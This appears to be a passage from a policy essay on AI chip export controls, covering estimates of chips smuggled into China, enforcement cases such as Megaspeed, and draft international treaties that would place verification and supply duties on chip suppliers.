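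Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. American officials can supervise an American company more easily, which helps prevent diversion. But both companies may have the same kinds of customer, so the exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage that has little to do with what those customers train. The remote-access control still applies to both companies.

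BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its export control system. The United States in effect imposes a duty of diligence on other governments. The Arms Trade Treaty also gives importing states duties to prevent diversion, but they accepted those duties by joining.

New rules also require chip manufacturers and packaging companies such as TSMC to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut this presumption for chips whose designers come from countries subject to the licence requirement. The duty falls mostly on companies in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia, and BIS can impose it on them through the foreign direct product rule.

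Finally, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. But it kept one of the rule's most far-reaching changes, a version of the foreign direct product rule through which the US claims control over foreign-made AI chips going anywhere in the world.

### Duties that one government can change

A supplier has good reasons to act alone. BIS wrote a worldwide rule without having to persuade Russia, which has blocked new entries on the Wassenaar lists, and it closed much of the remote-access gap on the day it published the November rule. The American export control statute requires rules that can adapt to changing circumstances, and AI changes faster than treaties usually do. Even so, BIS did not change its 2009 position on cloud computing until November 2026.

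In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and calls for targeted restrictions combined with steady investment in American innovation. Even if controls cannot keep the United States ahead, the delay might be worthwhile if governments used the time to make AI safer, though none of the American rules requires them to.

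The United States has also traded its controls for other things, which is a more serious problem for AI safety. It took a share of the revenue when it allowed H200 sales. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, it suspended for a year its rule extending controls to firms at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists (International Trade Insights gives the terms). In return, China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium and other materials, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A government may have good reasons for such a deal, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm had no part in it. A treaty would give their governments at least some standing to object.

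Buyers cannot rely on the controls either. A Polish company that began building windowless server halls in February 2025 to qualify as an approved operator would have found in May that the approval was no longer worth having. Other supplier states face the same uncertainty, since the Netherlands or Japan might align its controls with an American policy that changes a few months later.

Despite the reversals, BIS has stated in official documents under two presidents that advanced computing power can help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. If a customer with a licensed shipment of H200s later did either, the United States could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. These statements would not prove complicity, which requires knowledge of a particular wrong, but they would support the argument that BIS had a duty to inquire into the customer's plans.

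A treaty could keep some of the speed of national rules by letting each supplier tighten its own controls at any time, while requiring it to consult the other parties before loosening them. Under such a treaty, the United States could have issued the November rule immediately, but before the H200 decision it would have had to explain its reasoning to the other parties, including why a 25 per cent tariff made the sales acceptable.

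## Chips diverted to China: what exporters knew and did

Conditions on an export licence work only if the chips stay with the buyer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but traders have taken large numbers of them there anyway. This diversion affects what supplier states owe, because a government that knows its exports often reach unauthorised users has less excuse for not checking later sales.

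### How many chips

The first estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips would reach China illegally that year, and gave reasons to expect much larger operations later. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the size of a typical order, a range of plausible values, then sampled from those ranges many times to produce a spread of totals. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

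The most detailed estimate since then is *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. It covers chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025 and counts them in H100 equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. *Diversion and resale* uses two methods. The first adds up public allegations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The second uses journalists' accounts of how many vendors sell restricted chips inside China and how many each one sells. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and a blend of the two gave 660,000. That is roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import over three years.

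| Estimate | Period | Median, H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The middle row comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch's researchers modelled the resale market largely as CNAS had.

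Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppose half of the 300,000 alleged chips really reached China. The total would be 1.5 million if journalists and investigators had found 10 per cent of all smuggled chips, 600,000 if they had found 25 per cent, and under 190,000 if they had found 80 per cent. Epoch's researchers treat this whole range of detection rates as plausible.

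Two unproven cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch's list. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, the evidence is a gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number at its sites. By contrast, a plea deal supports the list's figure of 1,776 chips for a company called Hao Global.

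Customs figures are consistent with large-scale smuggling but don't prove it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole difference were smuggled AI servers, it would represent 128,000 chips at $25,000 each. But two countries may record the same shipment differently, and many servers contain no restricted chips.

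### Lawful sales and rentals

Chinese companies also obtain American computing power legally. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales could permit exports of up to a million chips, which is more than Epoch's median estimate of all chips smuggled through the end of 2025. Whether China receives that many depends on licences and on the Chinese government.

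Chip purchases by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary are lawful if they were licensed or made before the licence requirement took effect in November 2023. Nobody seems to have published a count of the chips these subsidiaries hold.

Renting is probably a larger source, but it is hard to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Customers everywhere can rent these chips, so the estimate is only an upper limit on what Chinese customers could rent. Epoch's smuggling figures exclude rented chips, which US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use until the November 2026 rule.

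How chips reach China matters for responsibility. Smuggled chips show that a government's controls failed or that it did not enforce them, while licensed H200s reach China because the US government decided to allow it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-centre company incorporated in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, finds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, for at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is grounds for suspicion, but some of those processors could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

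The US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement on 17 November that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. They said Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police and customs officers suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

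On 24 June 2025, BIS officers inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. The American government describes the visit as an enforcement action carried out with Singaporean law enforcement, while the Singaporean ministry describes it as a voluntary check and says Singapore had not previously known of American interest in the company. Singapore's police interviewed the chief executive the same day and took her passport.

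The Department of Justice then took over the American case as a criminal investigation. In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the chief executive, who had by then left the post, had committed an offence over the declarations, but they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They gave her a warning, and the authorities barred her from returning.

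The case drew wide attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him through a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Neither the United States nor Singapore has confirmed the reported targeting, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and China denies it. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance.

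Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. It said its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant only as part of routine monitoring (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). The ministry is working with customs to find out whether the companies re-exported any chips. On 19 November, a deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

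The table shows what was publicly known by early December 2026.

| Government | Under investigation | Charges against Megaspeed | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible export control crimes | None known | None announced |
| Singapore | Possible false declarations by the company and six people | None known | Insufficient evidence against the former chief executive over the declarations |
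| Malaysia | Possible re-export of imported chips | None known | None announced |

No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but a government can ask more questions without such a finding. The American and Singaporean investigations show that both governments had reasons to ask.

### Singapore's case over 917 servers

Prosecutors in Singapore have gone further with another group of companies. After an anonymous tip, they charged three men with fraud in February 2025. In July 2026 they charged four companies, three of them in the Aperia group. The main allegation is that Aperia executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The authorities say the servers went to Malaysia and probably contained items under US export controls.

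On 13 November 2026 a fifth person faced 41 charges over 917 servers. He held senior posts at two other companies, which allegedly acquired the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, and the allegations have not been proved. If each server held eight H100s, the 917 servers would contain 7,336 chips. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, those chips could perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union AI Act, in about 39 days.

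Singapore is prosecuting the case as fraud, although the servers went to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes alone, so its prosecutors need an offence under Singaporean law, such as lying to a supplier. If Dell or Supermicro had never asked who would use the servers, prosecutors might have had no false answer to prosecute.

### Purchases by Chinese universities

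C4ADS found from buyers' own records that Chinese universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and some are on a US blacklist (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. If they were H100s, they would need about 14 years to perform 10^25 operations, so they hardly matter for training the largest models. But a few chips are enough to run a trained model or do smaller military research, and because the buyers have ties to the defence industry, that kind of misuse is a reasonable concern. The records cover only six months and only purchases that name the chips, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

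### Taiwan's planned controls

In June 2026, sending AI chips from Taiwan to China without permission was not a crime under Taiwanese law, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Taiwan had put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on an export blacklist in 2025, but it had no general ban on AI chip sales to Chinese buyers. Officials warned sellers that such sales might break American rules. In May 2026, when Taiwan detained suspected chip smugglers for the first time, the authorities had to accuse them of falsifying documents instead.

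This gap could last because the United States already claimed control over the chips under its foreign direct product rule, so Taiwan could leave the prohibition to Washington and avoid a quarrel with Beijing. But American officials cannot arrest anyone in Taiwan, and Taiwanese prosecutors had to find an offence under Taiwanese law, so nobody was well placed to stop a shipment at a Taiwanese port.

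In October 2026, Taiwan announced plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the plan to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Under that deal, signed earlier that year, the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent and Taiwan promised investment in American technology.

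The measures do not appear to be in force. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that on 4 November the ministry was still planning to align its rules with the foreign direct product rule, and as of early December there were no reports that the measures had taken effect. Once they take effect, Taiwan will be able to prosecute the export itself. But Taiwan promised them only to the United States, in exchange for lower tariffs, and may not keep the promise if the tariff deal ends.

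### When each government had enough warning

If the no-harm rule covers exports, a government has a duty to inquire once it can foresee a risk. Each government along the route received its warnings at a different time.

CNAS gave the United States a general warning in October 2023, when known diversions were small. By August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had each reported that dozens of vendors were selling restricted chips in China. From then on, at the latest, BIS should have treated large orders by little-known companies in Southeast Asia as risky and checked a large share of them after delivery.

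Commerce had specific suspicions about Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Investigators may have stayed quiet to avoid alerting Megaspeed, which would justify some delay. Evertiq points out that the joint statement does not include how much Megaspeed bought in the meantime. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge how much harm the delay did.

Unless Megaspeed counted as headquartered in China, these sales may not have needed a US licence, because the licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia began only in November 2026. If no licence was needed, the complaint against the US government would be that it checked too little, which is a matter of due diligence rather than complicity.

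Diverted chips are also not necessarily dangerous. The United States now licenses exports of H200s to China, so it evidently considers the arrival of such chips tolerable in itself. The stronger objection to smuggling is that smuggled chips are not subject to the conditions attached to licensed ones, such as screening remote users, and that no government knows who has them.

Singapore had a specific warning by February 2025 and began investigating that month. It could not follow the servers beyond Malaysia alone, and its Ministry of Home Affairs says the police could not rely on the companies' declarations. In July 2025, and repeatedly from September, the police asked American authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, but the ministry says they received little. The United States had investigated Megaspeed for months before Singapore learned of it. Article 11 of the Arms Trade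 Treaty requires states along a shipment's route to share information about diversion, and a similar duty for chips would have helped both countries.

Malaysia had public notice on 3 March 2025, when Singapore's home affairs minister said that suspect servers had gone there and might have travelled further. In July it began requiring a permit to export, re-export or trans-ship powerful American AI chips. Four months is reasonably quick for a new control, but Malaysia requires no permit to import the chips, so its officials have no licensing records of what each buyer planned to do with them. The suspicion has also hurt other businesses. Bankers say about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres have stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

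Taiwan was the slowest to act. If its officials were warning sellers about diversion, they must have foreseen it, and they also had access to the press reports of 2024. By 2025 they had reason to make their own checks, at least a year before they proposed making the exports a crime. Fear of Chinese retaliation explains some of the delay, but it is a better excuse for avoiding a public ban than for not inspecting shipments.

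Of the governments along the smuggling route, only China has no reason to help stop diversion. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so suppliers cannot expect Chinese police to trace them. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have all banned the same weapons, so an importing state has its own duty to enforce the ban. No equivalent agreement covers chips, which leaves exporting and transit states to prevent diversion.

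### Custody records, inspections and location checks

A chain-of-custody record shows everyone who has held a chip between the factory and the data centre. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify distributors and require the use of approved carriers, which would use digital waybills and report to BIS. CNAS suggests that exporters and owners notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes hands, and thinks BIS already has the power to require this. With such records, Singapore's police could have compared the companies' declarations with reports from other countries, without waiting for Supermicro. But people can falsify these records, and the Aperia charges are about false statements, so somebody also has to inspect the servers.

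An inspector can detect a large loss without counting every chip. Suppose that 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, or 37 per cent, really were missing, and that they went missing as whole servers. If an inspector asked to see ten servers chosen at random from the import records, the chance of finding all ten would be 0.63^10, or about 1 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the servers were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

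The checks must also be repeated. Epoch's list includes a reported $120 million order that was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, and Epoch still counts those chips as diverted. Foreign officials can visit only if the host government agrees, and a treaty could secure that agreement in advance. It could also define what a visit certifies, since a company may otherwise present any official's tour of a data centre as approval.

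BIS has had little money for enforcement. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that just three reported smuggling cases had produced about $140 million in profits, compared with the bureau's enforcement budget of about $55 million. CNAS supported raising the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. The United States collects a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China, so it can hardly claim that inspections are too expensive.

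Location checks could cover the time between visits. CNAS recommends software that lets owners prove that their chips are not in China, and wants BIS to require this proof periodically as a condition of export. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in the Malaysian state of Johor within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away, and the nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is in China, because networks cause delays, but inspectors could use repeated failures to decide where to go first.

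Custody records and random inspections are reasonable requirements to impose now on large shipments. The methods are familiar and cost little compared with servers that sell for about $200,000 each. Location checks need more care because buyers may fear that a supplier state will use the same software to watch them or switch off their chips. A treaty should therefore limit the software to confirming which country the chips are in, and have someone other than the supplier examine the code.

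None of these measures shows who is renting the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore argues for a know-your-customer scheme that would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks do.

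## What draft AI treaties would require of chip suppliers

Supplier states can start keeping custody records and inspecting shipments without a treaty, but they would need one to get inspectors into foreign data centres and to stop each other from relaxing controls. The most detailed drafts come from researchers, not governments. The three main drafts give suppliers duties because suppliers are able to carry them out, not because they are to blame, and contain arguments that doing so is in the suppliers' own interest. The drafts differ on what suppliers should get in return and who should supervise them.

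### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield bases his Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear rule that makes inspections a condition of supply. Parties could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safeguards. He expects those states' domestic rules to require risk assessments before the largest training runs and independent tests of the resulting models. A state that failed the agency's review could still buy ordinary chips and regain full access by correcting its faults.

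The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases.

1. Suppliers give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a register until someone destroys it. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder signs for the chips, and auditors check a random sample. If a distributor in Singapore signs for 100 servers and auditors find 60, the distributor must account for the other 40.
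3. Suppliers build controls into the chips. One such control limits how fast chips exchange data, which makes it hard to combine thousands of them for a single training run. Another makes a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a signed permission.
4. The parties refuse large shipments to any state that stays outside the agency's system.

Supplier states and their companies would do most of the work in the first three phases. Belfield does not propose paying them. He argues that the states would join because a country with lax rules could become a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, which would undercut their companies and expose the states to its accidents.

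The early phases would fix a gap in current export controls. Ansari observes that these controls depend on officials being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale, but do not themselves provide a way to check. Suppliers may not have to wait for an international agency before they start checking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks could be working in about a year, and BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out.

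### Old chips and a small group of allies

Belfield's threat to withhold chips works only if buyers need a steady supply. He argues that they do, because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company without them soon falls behind its competitors.

Withholding new chips would put pressure on a company that wants to lead the market, but much less on a government that only wants one dangerous model. Suppose a government buys 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and then expels the inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable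 model in about a day. The chips would no longer be good enough to compete with the leading laboratories, but they could do more harm than when they were new.

Belfield also relies on the fact that the agreement needs active support from only the five main suppliers, which already cooperate on export controls. He expected American support for those controls to last because both parties backed them. But now that the United States has opened the way to H200 sales to China, the Dutch government would find it harder to explain to ASML why it should give up Chinese orders for a common policy.

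The H200 decision also weakens one of Belfield's replies to his critics. He answered the objection that his agreement would antagonise China by saying that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. China can now obtain some of those chips without admitting inspectors.

Another objection is that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the growth of rival chip industries. Belfield replied in 2024 that export controls already created these incentives, that smuggling was relatively small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. The first point still holds, but Epoch AI attributes a third of China's AI computing power to smuggled chips, which is not a small share. The Dutch research institute Clingendael also notes claims that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has already made 5-nanometre chips. If the claims are right, the latest Western chipmaking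 machines are less necessary than suppliers have assumed.

### Article VI of the superintelligence treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building artificial superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban.

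Under Article VI, the agency follows every new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre. It monitors production of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that the agency cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Sales to states outside the treaty are subject to a presumption of denial.

The agency would normally approve chip sales between parties, but it would judge each such sale of chipmaking tools on the risk that the tools would be diverted or the buyer would leave the treaty. According to the notes to Article VI, AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making them for many. A country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

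An EUV machine that does the lithography for 1.7 million AI chips a year could do it for 17 million in a decade, not far short of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. The argument is weaker for EUV machines, though, than for simpler equipment that a country's own technicians could maintain, because a country that left the treaty would lose ASML's parts and servicing.

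Other articles would burden suppliers more than Article VI. Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, so Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would lose much of their future business. This restriction would also undermine Belfield's argument about stockpiles, because chips do not become outdated if nobody may design better ones. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would be a minor burden for a country with one data centre, but South Korea would have to dismantle much of its chip industry, including factories that make chips for phones.

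In return, parties may keep making and using AI chips under supervision. The draft offers suppliers no compensation. The notes describe being able to make chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. Protective responses range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack, and can target states outside the treaty. This is a doubtful way to recruit suppliers because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if an unlawful threat of force brought it about, and a treaty cannot remove a non-party's legal protection against attack.

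### A veto for Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California revised the draft in November 2025. In the earlier text, a 15-member council supervised the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had permanent seats, and regional elections filled the other ten. The revised council begins with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to its decisions.

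The change matters most for chipmaking tools. Any transfer "within or between" parties now needs the council's consensus. China could therefore stop ASML from delivering a machine to TSMC, or Applied Materials from delivering one to an American factory. The United States could block a Chinese toolmaker's sale to a factory in Shanghai. The council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop countries from accumulating enough to break out of the agreement quickly.

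Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that no agreement can work without these two powers and that fewer members can adapt the rules faster. They expect that the council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea should make a council seat a condition of joining the agreement, since otherwise they would hand control of their main source of influence to two larger powers. The revision does spare them a share of the regular budget, which the earlier draft divided among all parties and the council's members would now pay.

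Neither the United States nor China wants such an agreement, as Scher and colleagues still acknowledged in their July 2026 conference version. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) responds that governments often lack the will to adopt a policy until a crisis or public pressure suddenly creates it. It outlines a gradual route in which the two countries first track their own chips and share limited information, then negotiate binding limits on training later. But if a crisis brought them together, they might settle the terms before suppliers could object, so suppliers have reason to work out their demands in advance.

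*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that less powerful states start a coalition without the United States and China to deter anyone, including those two countries, from building superintelligence. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, the coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking tools, memory and chips. But the three Asian suppliers rely on American military protection, so they would take a grave risk by using that threat against the United States.

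### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes three commitments for a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to a common safety standard and share the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls to stop nonmembers from undermining the other two commitments. These controls could extend beyond chips and chipmaking tools to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models.

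Members would write the safety standards into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would inspect how well they had done so, and members would also review one another. O'Keefe adds that the most powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to detect and correct failures. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it its access to advanced chips.

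For the smaller suppliers, the most valuable proposal may be O'Keefe's procedural suggestion that members establish rules to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". If those rules had existed in 2025 and 2026, the Netherlands and Japan could have demanded consultation before Washington changed its chip policy. Belfield's agreement does not offer them comparable protection.

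The benefits could include cheap access to advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients, especially in the Global South, to help design the package from the beginning. He also warns that a state might accept shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Internet access to models and computing power is safer to share than hardware because the provider can withdraw it. But participants in the Barbados summit of November 2026 asked for regional pools of processors, which they could keep. A treaty that offered them only access that could be withdrawn might not attract them.

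O'Keefe admits nobody yet knows how to verify such an agreement at an acceptable cost or how to fund it reliably. He also accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the arrangement unless China joined.

### Chips that suppliers have already sold

Newer work suggests that supply controls are not enough to enforce an AI treaty, even if every supplier cooperates. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight plans for enforcing AI agreements, including the MIRI revision. They expect that inspectors could track new chips, because so few factories make them, and could supervise known data centres. Finding chips that are already in unknown places would be harder. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but leave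 roughly a million unaccounted for.

Small data centres are hard to find because they look like ordinary buildings. The times below assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of capacity.

| H100 equivalents | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
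| 100 | Nothing distinctive; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

A shipping container of H100s could exceed the superintelligence treaty's training limit in less than ten months. If the owner made an effort to hide them, 10,000 chips or more might escape notice. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would permit more capable models.

This evidence suggests a duty that suppliers could meet at little cost: giving inspectors their past sales records. Nvidia and the server makers know who first bought most of the chips, even if they do not know who has them now. Scher and colleagues list such records as one way governments could find hidden chips. Because the duty would apply to lawful sales, a treaty should protect honest sellers from punishment for what the records show.

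Few of the eight plans put heavy duties on suppliers. Only the MIRI revision and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) control exports of chipmaking tools, and only these two limit chip production. The latter treats production quotas as one part of a "pause button" that governments could use to prevent dangerous training runs. A quota could be severe. If the world kept its stock at 20 million chips and each lasted five years, factories could make only 4 million a year, regardless of demand.

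### Compensation for lost sales and retaliation

A supplier loses less than the full price of the goods a treaty stops it from delivering. Suppose a treaty blocks a toolmaker's order for ten machines worth €200 million each. If the toolmaker sells six of them to other customers, it loses €800 million in revenue. If building the other four would have cost half of that, its loss is €400 million, a fifth of the original order. Research bans and production quotas would cost suppliers much more, because they would also reduce sales to treaty members.

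Whether anyone should compensate the supplier depends on why it has the duty. If international law already required it to refuse a reckless buyer, compensation would reward it for obeying the law. But if it had done nothing wrong, and the treaty chose it only because it could prevent a danger to everyone, other states should bear part of the cost.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for paying producers. It has a fund to help developing countries comply, and in 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its factories making chlorofluorocarbons. The main chip suppliers are too rich to qualify for a fund of that kind, so an AI treaty would need to base payments on how much a supplier loses rather than how poor it is.

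O'Keefe comes closest to compensating suppliers. He describes benefit-sharing as compensation for the costs of regulation and export controls, and would have the states that gain most from advanced AI contribute, but he directs the benefits mainly to poorer members. The Netherlands loses sales of chipmaking tools but has no leading AI developer, so it is unclear whether it would pay or receive. Belfield would answer that suppliers already bear the cost of export controls on China. That is only partly true, because his agreement would also restrict sales to other countries with weak oversight, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as possible examples. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. Even if they are right, that is a reason to accept the total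 cost and does not explain why ASML's shareholders should bear so much of it.

Money is a poor remedy for retaliation. If China stopped selling a supplier the rare earths it needs for motors and electronics, money would not replace them. Treaty members could instead promise to share stocks of critical materials and respond jointly to pressure on any one of them. The European Union has had a law for joint responses to economic coercion since 2023, but of the five main suppliers, it protects only the Netherlands.

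Suppliers might not get such terms. *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested empirically how much influence middle powers gain from controlling part of the AI supply chain. Still, suppliers have the most bargaining power before they sign, because afterwards other members can accuse them of breaking the treaty if they withhold cooperation.

### How Taiwan could take on treaty duties

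Under Article VI, ASML could not normally supply TSMC if Taiwan stayed outside the treaty. Taiwan's disputed status need not keep it out, because it has already accepted international obligations in other ways.

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. The organisation's founding agreement admits customs territories that have full autonomy over their external trade, whether or not they are states. Taiwan has the same trade obligations as other members and can bring and answer complaints. A chip treaty could copy this wording for its rules on export licences and shipping records. It would be less suitable for limits on AI training or inspections inside factories, because these go well beyond trade.

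Fisheries agreements offer a more flexible model. Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, traces this model to a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, which allowed "fishing entities" to take part in regional conservation bodies. One such body is the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC). In the WCPFC's *Chinese Taipei Arrangement*, Taiwan declared that it would accept the commission's rules once it had met its domestic legal requirements. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks* records that Taiwan signed on 5 September 2000 and confirmed its acceptance on 2 November 2004. The WCPFC regards the arrangement as legally binding.

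China has accepted such an arrangement at least once. China and Taiwan both took part in negotiations on a North Pacific fisheries convention. According to the Taipei Times (2013), Taiwan can vote in the resulting organisation under the name Chinese Taipei, but is not a contracting party and cannot hold the chair.

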